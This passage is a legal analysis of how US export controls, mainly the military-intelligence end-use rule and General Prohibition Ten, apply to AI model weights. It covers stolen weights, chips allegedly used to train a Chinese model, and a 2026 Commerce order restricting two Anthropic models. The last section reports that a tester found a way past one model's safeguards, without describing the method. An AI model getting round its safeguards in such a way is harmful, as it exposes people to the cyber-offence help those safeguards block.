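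It can be hard to prove that a sender of model weights knew of a military end use, partly because the same file serves civilian and military customers, so its contents don't show what a particular customer will use it for. A supplier of a general model can say that it expected the customer to write advertisements, whereas a supplier of torpedo parts cannot easily claim to have expected a civilian use.

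But catch-all controls exist for products like this. According to the Washington Tariff & Trade Letter, Emily Weinstein and Kevin Wolf argue that these controls could be applied to large language models. They note that the government created the rules in the early 1990s for widely available items that could also be used to make missiles and nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Inspecting an ordinary pump doesn't show what it will be used for either, so the government proves its case from what the seller knew about the buyer.

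Changes after delivery are a more serious difficulty. A customer can receive a general model in March and fine-tune it on military data in September, on its own computers and without telling anyone. If the developer had no reason to expect this in March, it had no knowledge at delivery, and the later fine-tuning doesn't change that. The definition of knowledge does cover future events, so a developer that was aware in March of a high probability that the customer would adapt the model for military intelligence would have had knowledge, but the government would need evidence of that awareness at the time.

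The customer's own conduct may be a violation. Arnold & Porter (2026) explains that a change of end use or end user counts as an in-country transfer even if the item does not move, so a company that puts the weights to a forbidden use may need a licence itself. BIS has enforced this rule for EAR99 goods. It alleged that the Chinese affiliate of Exyte, an engineering group, helped transfer 884 such items, including flowmeters and pressure sensors, to a chip maker on the Entity List. According to JD Supra's *BIS Imposes $1.5 Million Penalty on Exyte for Unlicensed In-Country Transfers*, BIS alleged that the affiliate knew who the end user was.

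That route looks less promising for weights. Exyte voluntarily told BIS about the transfers, and a Chinese company working for its own country's military intelligence is unlikely to do the same. The company could also argue that fine-tuning had produced a new, foreign-made model outside the EAR.

The lack of customs records matters mostly for copies made after the first transfer. When a developer sends weights directly to a customer, there will normally be a contract, correspondence and a server log, and exporters must keep records of transactions subject to the EAR for five years. If the customer passes the file to a second company and that company passes it to an army, the US government may never see a record. Even if the file is found at a military base, that does not show that the original sender expected it to go there.

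"Near-impossible" is therefore too strong for a negotiated sale to a customer the developer has dealt with directly. High probability is a lower standard than certainty, and circumstantial evidence can meet it. Carlson and Huneke compare this with foreign bribery law, which uses the same concept. In *United States v. Kozeny*, the evidence of high probability was that the defendant knew corruption was pervasive in the country and especially common in privatisations, had seen press reports about his partner, and had put shell companies between himself and that partner. An equivalent case about weights might combine a customer's known defence contracts, press reports about its intelligence work and an unexplained intermediary. May's claim is much more accurate for customers several steps removed from the developer, where the developer may really have known nothing.

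### What is known about military use of open models

Evidence that militaries use commercial models can affect what a developer should suspect. *Mind the Gap* (Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker, 2024) warns that militaries are adapting general-purpose models for intelligence, surveillance and choosing targets. Most of its examples are American proposals, such as using generated images to help Pentagon computers recognise battlefield conditions. It argues that the availability of commercial models could give adversaries similar capabilities, but this argument does not document a particular transfer.

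A more specific example became public in November 2024, when Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them at institutes under the army's Academy of Military Science, had adapted one of Meta's early open-weight Llama models. Their June 2024 paper described ChatBIT, a tool for military dialogue and question answering. This is good evidence that military researchers had built on a US model, but not that the army had deployed the tool.

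Meta broke no export rule by publishing Llama, but the dates show how the timing requirement would apply to a private transfer. Meta released its early Llama models in 2023, and the public learned about ChatBIT more than a year later. If Meta had instead sent unpublished weights to a Chinese company in 2023, a paper from 2024 would not show what Meta knew when it sent them. The paper would be much stronger evidence of knowledge if the same researchers asked a US developer for unpublished weights today.

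General reports about Chinese military AI are weaker evidence. The May 2025 guidance repeats BIS's view that China uses advanced chips and the systems containing them for military planning, electronic warfare and signals intelligence. Every US developer can read the guidance, but a general statement about China does not make it highly probable that a given furniture company in Guangzhou works for the army, any more than general corruption in a country proves that a particular contract involved a bribe.

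### One transfer with three sets of facts

Suppose a US developer sells the unpublished EAR99 weights of a general model to a mapping company in Chengdu that is not on the Entity List. The company secretly plans to adapt the model to find ships in satellite images and to install a copy at the Intelligence Bureau of the Joint Staff Department.

Suppose the company places an ordinary commercial order, saying it wants the model for city maps and customer service. It has a normal website, names its owners and signs an end-use certificate. The developer has no duty to investigate further, and § 744.22 does not require a licence. If a copy later turns up at the Bureau, BIS has no case against the developer under that rule, because knowing that the customer is Chinese and that maps have military uses does not amount to awareness of a high probability.

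**Red flags without an admission.** The facts are the same, except that the developer's sales manager notices that the company's Chinese website advertises work for military reconnaissance units, while the English one mentions only city planning. The company also refuses to name the client for this project. The developer must ask questions. If the company shows that the reconnaissance work ended years ago and produces a contract with a city government for the new project, the developer could reasonably go ahead, and should keep a record of why.

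If the sales manager says nothing and sends the file, BIS has a plausible civil case. It can attribute the manager's knowledge to the developer and argue that sending the file without asking was conscious disregard. The developer would reply that the website showed that the company did some work for military intelligence, but not that this project was part of it. The outcome would probably depend on what the manager wrote at the time. A message such as "better not to ask who it's for" would make BIS's case much stronger. A criminal conviction would be difficult without evidence that someone at the developer also knew the sale was unlawful.

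Suppose that, before the transfer, the mapping company's engineer emails the developer to say that the adapted model will run at the Intelligence Bureau and to ask whether it can handle images of warships. The developer then has positive knowledge, and sending the weights without a licence violates § 744.22 even if the company also uses them for city maps. BIS would have a strong civil case. For a criminal case, prosecutors would look for evidence like the Cadence emails, such as a warning from the developer's export lawyer that the sale needed a licence, or an instruction to take the Bureau's name out of the file.

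If the email named only a navy torpedo project, it would conclusively prove a military use. But the developer, like the university laboratory's supplier, would not need a licence unless BIS had told it to get one.

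## General Prohibition Ten: dealing in items tied to a violation

General Prohibition Ten (GP10) forbids dealing in an item subject to the EAR while knowing that somebody has broken the export rules in connection with that item, is about to, or intends to. Without such a violation, GP10 does not apply, even if everyone involved knows that an army will receive the item. It contains no military test, although people often describe it as a catch-all for exports to foreign militaries.

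A US company needs no licence to email unpublished EAR99 weights to the Chinese university laboratory that wanted a model for its torpedo project, provided the university is on no list and BIS has sent no notice. Because that export is lawful under the EAR, a bank that lends the laboratory money for the purchase does not break GP10, even if it has read the torpedo contract. A breach of the State Department's weapons rules would not trigger GP10 either, because GP10 requires a violation of the EAR, ECRA, or an order, licence or other authorisation issued under them.

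### The acts, the item, the violation and the knowledge

The Bureau of Industry and Security lists 16 kinds of act in § 736.2(b)(10). Most do not involve sending anything abroad, so GP10 can apply to lenders, cloud companies and technicians as well as exporters.

| Forbidden acts | Example with a file of weights |
|---|---|
| Sell, buy, order, loan | A reseller buys a copy to license to its own customers |
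| Finance | A bank lends the buyer the money |
| Export, reexport, transfer, transport, forward | A contractor relays the file to another country |
| Store, conceal | A cloud company keeps the file on its servers |
| Use | A company runs the model |
| Remove, dispose of | An administrator moves the file or deletes it |
| Otherwise service | An engineer fixes faults in the model for whoever holds it |

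The ban also applies to foreigners. In a provision about goods in Libya, BIS's *Activities involving items that may have been illegally exported* restates the ban as covering every person, "including a non-U.S. Third Party".

GP10 applies only to items subject to the EAR, so it does not cover published weights. Its text also refers to items that have been or will be exported, reexported or transferred. BIS repeats the ban in slightly broader words in § 764.2(e), part of its enforcement rules. That version includes negotiations to facilitate any of the forbidden acts, and it covers an item "otherwise subject to the EAR", which could be a file that has never left California. Congress put much the same ban in the statute, where *50 U.S.C. § 4819 Penalties* adds that a person may go ahead with valid authorisation.

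The violation can be in the past or the future. Suppose a customer stores unpublished weights with a cloud company in Virginia and tells its account manager that it will send them to China's Intelligence Bureau next week without a licence. Nobody has exported anything yet, but the cloud company now knows of an intended violation and risks breaking GP10 if it keeps storing the weights.

General Prohibition Ten requires knowledge of a violation. As elsewhere in the EAR, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability. It is unclear whether the person must also know that the conduct was unlawful. A cloud company could argue that it knew the facts but did not know that they amounted to a violation. BIS could reply that the EAR define knowledge as knowledge of circumstances, so a company aware of every fact that makes a transfer unlawful has the required knowledge. Even on that reading, the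 company must know more than who received the weights. It must be aware of a high probability that the transfer needed a licence and had none, or at least of the facts that made this so.

### How proof of military use comes in

Most unpublished weights are EAR99, so sending them abroad usually breaks the EAR only if an end-use rule, an embargo or a restriction on a named party applies. If the government relies on an end-use rule such as § 744.22, on military intelligence, it has to prove a long chain to win a GP10 case:

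1. The weights were subject to the EAR.
2. Somebody exported, reexported or transferred them.
3. The transfer was for a use or user that the end-use rule covers, such as an army intelligence bureau.
4. The person who made the transfer knew about that use or user at the time.
5. Nobody had a licence for the transfer.
6. The defendant then dealt in the weights in one of the ways GP10 forbids.
7. When it did so, the defendant knew of the violation.

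If the violation is only intended, the government must prove the plan instead of a completed transfer. In either case, the end-use rule requires proof of military use, and GP10 requires proof of a further act and a further person's knowledge. GP10 therefore doesn't help a prosecutor who cannot prove the original violation, but it does cover people who had no part in that violation.

A GP10 case requires a violation tied to the item, and an honest sender may not have committed one. In the earlier example, the mapping company in Chengdu deceived the developer about its work for the Intelligence Bureau, so the developer's export broke no rule and cannot support a GP10 case against anyone else. The government would have to rely on something the mapping company did later, such as giving the Bureau a copy. Because the company knew where that copy was going, this could be an unlawful in-country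 transfer if the file was still subject to the EAR.

Some violations need no proof of military use at all. Any of these would do:

- sending weights to an embargoed country without a licence, even to a bank there;
- supplying an organisation on the Entity List whose entry covers all items;
- breaking an order that denies someone export privileges;
- breaking a condition of a licence, for instance by moving weights out of the data centre that BIS approved;
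- sending specialised weights that are on the control list to a country for which the list requires a licence.

If a developer sold its model weights to a shopping company in Iran without a licence, a hosting firm that stored them knowing about the unlicensed sale could violate General Prohibition Ten, even though neither the sale nor the hosting involved a military.

BIS's documents may have encouraged people to merge the end-use rules with General Prohibition Ten. Its policy statement on the end-use rules and AI training includes a boxed reminder not to proceed with a transaction while knowing of a violation (BIS, 2025). But its "Know Your Customer" guidance lists the catch-all sections and the ban on proceeding despite a violation as separate provisions, although both depend on knowledge.

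### The guidance on Huawei's Ascend chips

On 13 May 2025 BIS applied GP10 to a whole class of products, in BIS's *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025). The guidance concerns advanced chips from companies headquartered in China, Macau or another Country Group D:5 country. It names three made by the Chinese company Huawei, the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D, and presumes that GP10 restricts them. BIS reasoned as follows:

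1. The chips are powerful enough to meet the description in ECCN 3A090, the list entry for advanced chips.
2. They are probably subject to the EAR although foreign companies made them, because their design or manufacture probably relied on US software or technology, or on equipment derived from it.
3. Somebody therefore probably needed a licence to send the design files to the factory, and another to send the finished chips back to the designer. A licence may also have been necessary because a company on the Entity List took part.
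4. Unless BIS authorised those steps, making the chips probably involved a violation.
5. Anyone who uses, sells or finances the chips without authorisation therefore risks breaking GP10.

BIS told companies that before doing anything with such a chip, they should check with their supplier that authorisation existed for both the design files and the finished chip. It promised not to act against anyone who obtained a chip solely to analyse or test what it could do.

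Hughes Hubbard's *BIS lays groundwork for more high probability based enforcement* (2025) called this BIS's first guidance of its kind and concluded that data centres already running the chips would have to stop until they could confirm authorisation. The firm noted that BIS had warned banks in October 2024 about financing transactions that break the rules. According to CM Trade Law, a blog of the law firm Crowell & Moring, a company can overcome the presumption in theory but would find it hard in practice. BIS's exceptions for advanced chips do not help, because GP10 requires a separate waiver.

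The Commerce Department's press statement originally said that using Ascend chips "anywhere in the world" broke US export controls. The department soon changed this to a warning about "the risks of using" such chips, The Japan Times reported, but BIS left the guidance itself in place. China's Commerce Ministry replied that the new wording had not altered the measure's "discriminatory nature", according to MLex's *China slams US chip export rules as 'discriminatory,' demands immediate correction* (2025). The ministry then threatened legal action against anyone who helped carry out the US measures, as Export Compliance Daily's *China Threatens Legal Action on Firms Complying With US Guidance* (2025) reported. A company with business in both countries could therefore face US penalties for using the chips and Chinese penalties for refusing to.

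### Lichtenbaum's analysis

Peter Lichtenbaum, a Covington lawyer who once ran export administration at the Commerce Department, writes in *Unpacking The BIS Guidance On Chinese AI Chip Use* (2025) that BIS used to apply GP10 mostly to companies that reported their own mistakes. A company that found it had exported something unlawfully had to leave the item alone until BIS's enforcement office gave it a waiver.

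After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, BIS went further and published a list of aircraft that had apparently flown into Russia or Belarus in violation of the EAR. The list eventually named hundreds of aircraft. Anyone who refuelled or repaired one of them could no longer easily claim not to know about the violation. Lichtenbaum compares the list to an "is informed" letter addressed to a whole industry, and sees the Ascend guidance as following the same logic. Freshfields' *BIS Guidance Targets PRC Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) makes the same comparison.

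The comparison is useful for establishing knowledge but not for establishing that a violation occurred. An "is informed" letter creates a licence requirement, whereas the Ascend guidance only states BIS's view that someone else probably broke an existing one. If the maker of an Ascend chip had obtained every licence it needed, a company using that chip would not break GP10 by ignoring the guidance. Lichtenbaum expects that a company unable to show authorisation may be found liable. A BIS investigation may well go that way, but the text of GP10 does not shift the burden of proof to the company.

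Lichtenbaum mainly criticizes how broadly BIS interprets the forbidden acts. BIS officials told industry groups that a company would risk enforcement if it exported any item for a third party to build into a server containing one of these chips. They also said that updating software on such a server would count as servicing the chip if the software supported the chip's use. Lichtenbaum calls the legal basis for this position "unclear", because the exporter is arguably not using or servicing the chip that was the subject of the violation.

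The objection is stronger for the server part than for the software. Selling a cooling fan for the server does nothing to the chip, but supplying an update that makes the chip run better is arguably servicing it, given the words "in whole or in part". The same dispute could arise over weights. Repairing an unlawfully exported model looks like servicing it, but selling electricity to the data centre that runs it does not.

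### Why the presumption does not carry over easily to files

BIS can draw the same conclusion about every Ascend 910B because Huawei designed them all and they were manufactured in similar ways. An aircraft has a registration number and can be in only one place at a time. Once BIS has published the chip's model name or the aircraft's registration number, a data-centre operator or mechanic can check for it.

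Two identical copies of a model's weights can have different legal histories. A developer might lawfully license one copy to a company in Germany while an employee sends another to an army intelligence bureau. Inspecting a file would not show which copy it is. BIS could publish a digital fingerprint of the weights, a short code calculated from the file's contents, but the German company's copy would have the same fingerprint. Fine-tuning the model, or storing its numbers less precisely to save memory, would change the fingerprint without making the model much less useful.

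BIS could more easily apply General Prohibition Ten to a model whose developer has never given anyone a copy, because any copy outside the developer's control must have leaked or been stolen. BIS could name the model and warn the industry, and a cloud company that recognised it would then have trouble claiming not to know how its customer got it.

Even so, BIS could not presume an export violation. The Ascend presumption starts from a list entry, 3A090, so BIS can infer a licence requirement from what the chip is and where its makers are. Since 4E091 was removed, no entry covers ordinary model weights. Whether a copy left the United States unlawfully usually depends on who received it and what the sender knew, which can differ from copy to copy. A notice about one known transfer, naming the sender, the recipient and the holder of the file, would be much easier to defend than a presumption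 about a model.

### Closed weights that a third company hosts

Suppose an employee of a US developer knowingly sends unpublished EAR99 weights to a contractor that will install them at the Intelligence Bureau, and nobody has a licence. The employee has broken § 744.22. The contractor then runs the model on servers rented from a cloud company in Malaysia. The cloud company is storing the file and running it for its customer, which are acts that GP10 forbids, so its liability depends on what it knows.

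If the contractor uploads a large encrypted file without explanation, the cloud company probably doesn't know of any violation. If the contractor's engineers mention that the file is a leaked American model for a Chinese military-intelligence client, the company is probably aware of a high probability of a violation. Messages that mention only the client would be weaker evidence, because the company might reasonably assume that the model was home-grown or open-weight.

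When the company learns of the violation matters less under GP10 than under § 744.22, because storing and using a file are continuing acts. A company that accepts the weights innocently can still violate GP10 if it keeps running the model after finding out.

GP10 also forbids a person to "dispose of" or "remove" the item, so on a literal reading a company would need authorisation to delete the weights or send them back to the developer. BIS would have little reason to punish a company for deleting a military contractor's copy, but a cautious lawyer would tell the company to stop running the model, preserve the records and ask BIS before doing anything else.

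### Stolen weights

Theft is a crime under other laws, but it does not automatically violate the EAR. A thief in Seattle who copies a developer's weights and keeps them at home has not exported them. Hackers who take the file to China for an ordinary software company in Shenzhen have exported it, but EAR99 weights need no licence for a civilian customer there, so the hackers may not have violated any export control under the current rules. GP10 would then not apply to a company that bought the file from them, although that company could face charges for handling stolen secrets.

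The result changes if the hackers work for military intelligence. They know who will receive the weights, and § 744.22 requires a licence that nobody has. Anyone who then buys, hosts or runs the copy while aware of the violation can break GP10. The government might find it easier to prove knowledge here than after a sale, because a buyer has an obvious reason to suspect theft when an anonymous seller offers the secret weights of a well-known American model. But the buyer could suspect theft without knowing that military intelligence was behind it. While 4E091 was in the regulations, proof that a hacker had taken covered weights to China would normally have been enough to show a violation.

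GP10 was written for single objects, but a developer whose model is stolen still has its own copy and knows that a violation has occurred. "The item" probably means the particular copy that the thief took, together with any copies made from it. If it meant the information in the file, the developer could no longer use or sell its own model without permission from BIS, which can hardly be right. But the narrower reading requires the government to show that a suspect file comes from the stolen copy.

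A thief might also post the weights on a public website. If that counts as publication, which is unsettled, the file is no longer subject to the EAR, and people who download it do not violate GP10.

### A foreign model trained on unlawfully obtained chips

In July 2026 the White House accused Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, of using restricted American chips to build its model Kimi K3. *White House: Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (Stan, 2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House's science and technology office, made the accusation in a post on X. Kratsios said Moonshot had "acquired GB300-equipped servers" and had also used GB300 chips in Thailand, probably to train its models. US rules bar the sale of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, including the GB300, to Chinese firms. Kratsios also accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model. Moonshot did not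 respond to requests for comment, and Nvidia's chief executive disagreed with the accusation.

*Kimi K3 under fire, Part 1* (Li, 2026) reported that the US government was investigating. In November, *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026) described a Bloomberg report of documents in which Moonshot agreed to rent 32 servers inside China with B300 chips, another Blackwell product. Moonshot disputed the documents. These remain allegations, and the legal position depends on which of them are true.

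#### Whether the chips were tied to a violation

Buying chips and renting time on them raise different legal questions, and Ferreira (2026), in *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3*, reported that the government accused Moonshot of both. If somebody supplied Blackwell servers to Moonshot without a licence, that was a violation connected with the servers. Moonshot would then break GP10 by using them if it knew about the violation, and so would a bank that knowingly financed the deal or a technician who knowingly repaired the servers. The alleged rental inside China also suggests a violation, since advanced chips need a licence to go there.

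It is less clear whether GP10 applies to chips bought by a foreign subsidiary of a Chinese company. BIS stated on 31 May 2026 that such purchases needed a licence wherever the subsidiary was. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reported that some officials disputed whether there had ever been a gap in the rules, and lawyers quoted in Liu's *What does Washington's latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?* (2026) regarded the statement as a clarification, not a new restriction. If the lawyers are right, earlier unlicensed sales to subsidiaries were violations. If there was a gap, those sales were lawful, and GP10 does not apply to the chips merely because a Chinese company bought them.

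The use of chips in Thailand is the weakest basis for a case. Suppose a Thai data centre had imported its GB300s lawfully and rented time on them to Moonshot. Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* that US export controls did not bar this kind of remote access before November 2026. A violation would have required something more, for instance that the operator lied about who the chips were for in order to obtain them, or knew that the resulting model would serve military intelligence. In the November rule, BIS takes a stricter view of some past arrangements, but Morrison Foerster calls its assertions about them "contestable".

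The distillation claim does not establish a violation either. Breaking Anthropic's terms of service does not breach the EAR, and querying a hosted model probably does not export its weights.

Since 19 November, it has been riskier for data centres to give Chinese companies large-scale remote access. The Bureau of Industry and Security gave operators already supplying these companies with significant computing power 90 days to obtain a licence. That week Moonshot abandoned a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre, according to The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*.

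#### Whether the taint reaches the weights

Suppose Moonshot trained K3 on unlawfully supplied chips. The chips are subject to the EAR, so GP10 restricts dealings in them. The weights are a separate item that a Chinese company produced abroad, and the foreign direct product rule that could have covered them ended when 4E091 did. GP10 therefore does not stop a company in Brazil from buying K3's weights from Moonshot and running them on its own lawfully obtained machines.

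That answer might have been different in July, when the rule for weights was still formally in the regulations. If training K3 took at least 10²⁶ operations and its weights were unpublished, the weights may have been subject to the EAR for a few months, although Commerce had promised not to enforce the rule. Even if they were, GP10 covers only items that are subject to the EAR when the person deals in them.

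The government would have a better argument if a US company obtained a private copy of K3's weights. Items in the United States are subject to the EAR wherever they came from, so the regulations would cover the unpublished weights once they reached a server in Texas. The government could then argue that Moonshot's training run was an unlawful use of the chips, and that this violation occurred "in connection with" the weights because the run produced them.

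The wording could support this argument, but the same reasoning would also cover a car that engineers had designed on a smuggled computer, once somebody brought the car to the United States. BIS's guidance does not mention models trained on Ascend chips, even though BIS wrote it to discourage people from using those chips for AI. The more natural reading is that the violation must concern the item the person deals in. If Moonshot published the weights, the argument would fail anyway, because published weights are outside the EAR even on a US server.

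Using K3 through Moonshot's service could be riskier than running a copy. If Moonshot ran the service on unlawfully supplied servers, BIS might argue that a business customer who knew this was using the chips "in part". That reading would be aggressive and open to the objection Lichtenbaum raised about server parts and software updates, but it would at least concern an item subject to the EAR.

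## Licence orders by letter: the June 2026 order on Anthropic's models

The end-use rules and GP10 both require the government to prove what a company knew. BIS can avoid much of that work by sending the company an "is informed" letter in advance. Under several end-use rules, BIS can use such a letter to require a licence for a particular item, use or recipient, whatever the company previously knew or believed. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used one to restrict two of Anthropic's models, the first time the government had enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

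### How a letter creates a licence requirement

Paragraph (b) of § 744.22, the military-intelligence rule, lets BIS require a licence for particular transactions in anything the EAR cover, including EAR99 weights, if BIS finds "an unacceptable risk" that the item will reach or serve military intelligence in the countries named in the rule. Unlike paragraph (a), it doesn't require the sender to know about the use or the user.

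Suppose US officials learn that the mapping company in Chengdu plans to install a copy of a US model at China's Intelligence Bureau, while the developer still believes that the order is for city maps. Paragraph (a) does not require a licence, because the developer does not know about the plan. But if BIS writes to the developer and names the mapping company, the developer needs a licence from then on, even if it thinks BIS is wrong. If it sent the weights without one, prosecutors could use the letter to show that it knew it needed a licence, which would make a criminal case much easier.

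Under paragraph (b), BIS itself decides whether a risk is unacceptable, and it does not have to find that anyone planned anything. The paragraph does not define "unacceptable" or require BIS to give reasons. BIS then reviews any licence application with a presumption of denial, as it does under paragraph (a).

A letter binds only the company that receives it. A second company that lawfully holds the same weights can still send them to the mapping company until it learns of the plan or gets its own letter. To bind everyone, BIS can use the same power publicly by amending the EAR or publishing a notice in the Federal Register.

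Commerce had used these letters for years before it sent one about a model. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that Commerce sent them fairly regularly to US exporters of chips and chip-making equipment, requiring licences for exports to particular Chinese customers that might be involved in work on weapons of mass destruction. The government does not publish the letters, but broader public restrictions often follow them. The June letter concerned a different kind of product and did not single out any customer.

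### From the letter of 12 June to its withdrawal

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5*. Mythos 5 was particularly good at finding weaknesses in software, and Anthropic meant it for government bodies and selected companies. Fable 5 was the public version and had safeguards that blocked cybersecurity tasks. Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, reportedly told officials that its researchers had found a way round those safeguards.

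On Friday 12 June, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable, an official told Axios. A source at Anthropic said the government telephoned at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models, citing a "national security threat" without further details. The letter arrived at about 5:30 p.m., and users had lost access to Fable by about 10 p.m. (Axios, *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026).

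Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter, which required Anthropic to get an individual licence before any export, reexport or in-country transfer of the two models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as reported in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Lutnick expressly included deemed exports, so the order covered Anthropic employees on work visas. He set no end date for the requirement and threatened criminal and civil penalties, but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

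Anthropic could not reliably separate foreign users from American ones, so it disabled both models for everyone. Applying for licences would not have solved the problem, because the licence process was built for individual exports and could hardly have handled a product that Anthropic described as deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Under § 744.22, each application would also have faced a presumption of denial.

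Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials on 15 June, and talks continued daily. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* describes. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to provide Mythos 5 to organisations listed in an annex, their foreign employees or its own foreign employees. The first order still applied to everyone else, and nothing changed for Fable 5. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time.

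The third letter, dated 30 June, withdrew the controls on both models. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) lists the commitments on which Lutnick based the decision. Anthropic agreed to look for and report security risks, to work with the government on how it releases current and future models, and to disclose malicious activity involving the two models. Commerce could reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed. Anthropic said it would begin restoring Fable on 1 July.

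### What the two sides said about the risk

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, gave the administration's account the day after the order. According to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026), Sacks wrote that a trusted partner of both the government and Anthropic had found a way past Fable's safeguards. He said the administration asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Amodei refused. According to Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*, Sacks said the administration then issued the control "reluctantly" and wanted to lift it once Anthropic had fixed the flaw.

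Anthropic replied that the flaw was narrow. Rozenshtein summarises its position as being that a tester had used the bypass to find a few minor software weaknesses, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find. Anthropic argued that no leading developer could release a new model if the government applied the same standard to everyone. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting the company. Some signatories were customers of Anthropic's competitors and used other models for the same defensive work.

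In both accounts, the government asked Anthropic to withdraw the model before sending the letter, but the accounts differ on how dangerous the flaw was. Legally, Anthropic's point about other models matters more than its complaint that the response was disproportionate. If a foreign intelligence service could get the same help from a rival's model, a licence requirement for Fable would do little to reduce the risk that § 744.22(b) addresses. The government may have had evidence that Fable was much more capable with its safeguards bypassed, but it did not publish any with the order.

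Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, defended the decision at a House budget hearing in July. He said it was based on an evaluation of the risks of disseminating the model and "wasn't based on a phone call," according to S&P Global (2026). Asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, Kessler pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which is also part of Commerce and assesses advanced models. He would not confirm or deny that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House beforehand.

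### A rule about named countries and an order about everyone

Lutnick relied on two legal grounds, § 744.22(b) and § 4817(b)(1) of ECRA. The first concerns military intelligence in a short list of countries, including China, Russia and Iran, but the order also covered a hospital in Toronto and a British engineer in San Francisco. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave BIS a factual basis for concern about foreign military intelligence, but calls a worldwide requirement on this ground "without precedent".

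The government can reasonably answer that the text of paragraph (b) names the countries whose military intelligence worries BIS, but does not require the export itself to go to one of them. BIS can require a licence for a shipment to Canada if there is an unacceptable risk that somebody will divert it to the GRU, Russia's military-intelligence agency. An online service seems especially exposed to diversion, because a GRU officer can open an account under a Canadian name.

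The word "specific" is harder for the government to explain. Paragraph (b) covers "specific exports", but an order covering every foreign person in the world specifies nothing about the transaction except the product. The section's history also suggests a narrower reading. The Bureau of Industry and Security created § 744.22 in *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls and Controls on Specific Activities* (2021). The bureau wrote there that the licence requirement would allow the government to review "transactions involving military intelligence or reconnaissance organizations" in countries already under military controls, sanctions or embargoes, a description that fits few of Fable's users.

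The inclusion of Anthropic's staff is the least convincing part. Commerce would have had to find an unacceptable risk that these employees, as a group, would pass the models to military intelligence. Two weeks later it exempted them all from the requirement for Mythos 5, the better of the two models at cybersecurity work. Anthropic's new commitments might explain some of that change, but the employees were the same.

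The Harvard Law Review essay adds that the letter did not explain which military-intelligence end uses the models made possible. That omission may matter less than it seems, because BIS can rely instead on the risk that a military-intelligence organisation will obtain the product for any purpose. "Military-intelligence end use" is defined more narrowly and is tied to weapons and other military items.

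Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce adviser now at the Carnegie Endowment, objected more broadly, writing that export control laws do not give the government "a roving license to ban unsafe products", as Gizmodo's *Feds' Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic's Most Powerful Models* reported. The way the dispute ended gives this some support, because Anthropic's reported commitments concerned security flaws, malicious activity and future releases, which a product-safety regulator might ask for, and none was specifically about screening out foreign intelligence services. The government could fairly reply that better safeguards make a model less useful to those services too. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* also quotes Lutnick justifying the withdrawal by citing the "diversion risks now presented" by the models.

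### Interim controls without interagency review

The second ground, § 4817(b)(1), lets Commerce impose interim controls on emerging technologies. It would suit a worldwide order better because it is not limited to military intelligence or to particular countries. But on a literal reading, the agencies must first identify the technology through a process that includes public comment.

Kessler told the House committee that the order had not gone through interagency review and did not need to. He explained that the departments of State, Defense and Energy review licence applications, but that BIS does not need their formal approval for an "is informed" letter. This answer works well for § 744.22(b), which gives the power to BIS and mentions no other department, but poorly for § 4817, because Congress made several agencies jointly responsible for identifying emerging technologies.

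Section 744.22(b) requires no prior process, but it applies only where there is a link to military intelligence in the listed countries. Section 4817(b)(1) does not require that link, but it appears to require prior process. A court could uphold the order if either ground were sufficient by itself. It would be harder to justify an order that relied on § 4817(b)(1) for its breadth and on § 744.22(b) to avoid the process.

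On 15 June, Rozenshtein called the government's legal framework "at least facially plausible" and compared it favourably with the Pentagon's earlier attempt to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk. He wrote this a day before Bloomberg published the letter. He assumed Commerce was relying on the EAR but did not know which section it had cited. His judgement is good support for the view that BIS can use letters to control a model, but weaker support for this letter, because he had not yet seen its mismatch with § 744.22.

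### Whether the order covered use through a hosted service

Lutnick required a licence to export, reexport or transfer the "models", but a user who only sends questions and receives answers has probably not received a model. Phillips-Robins thought the letter "so badly drafted it might not restrict API/chatbot access at all". (An API is the channel through which other companies' software uses a model.) Chris McGuire, a former White House and State Department official, told Schneider (2026) in *Emergency Pod* that Commerce could probably write an order that controlled API access, but that he could not tell whether it had done so without seeing the letter.

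Commerce plainly thought that the order covered remote use of the models. In the letter of 26 June, Lutnick wrote that safeguards were now sufficient to let certain partners "access" Mythos 5, and he allowed this by removing a licence requirement. If the order had covered only copies of the weights, most of these partners would not have needed an exemption to use the hosted service. But Commerce's view of its own order does not settle what the regulations allow. Mayer Brown notes that BIS's website still carried advisory opinions treating remote use of software as outside export controls.

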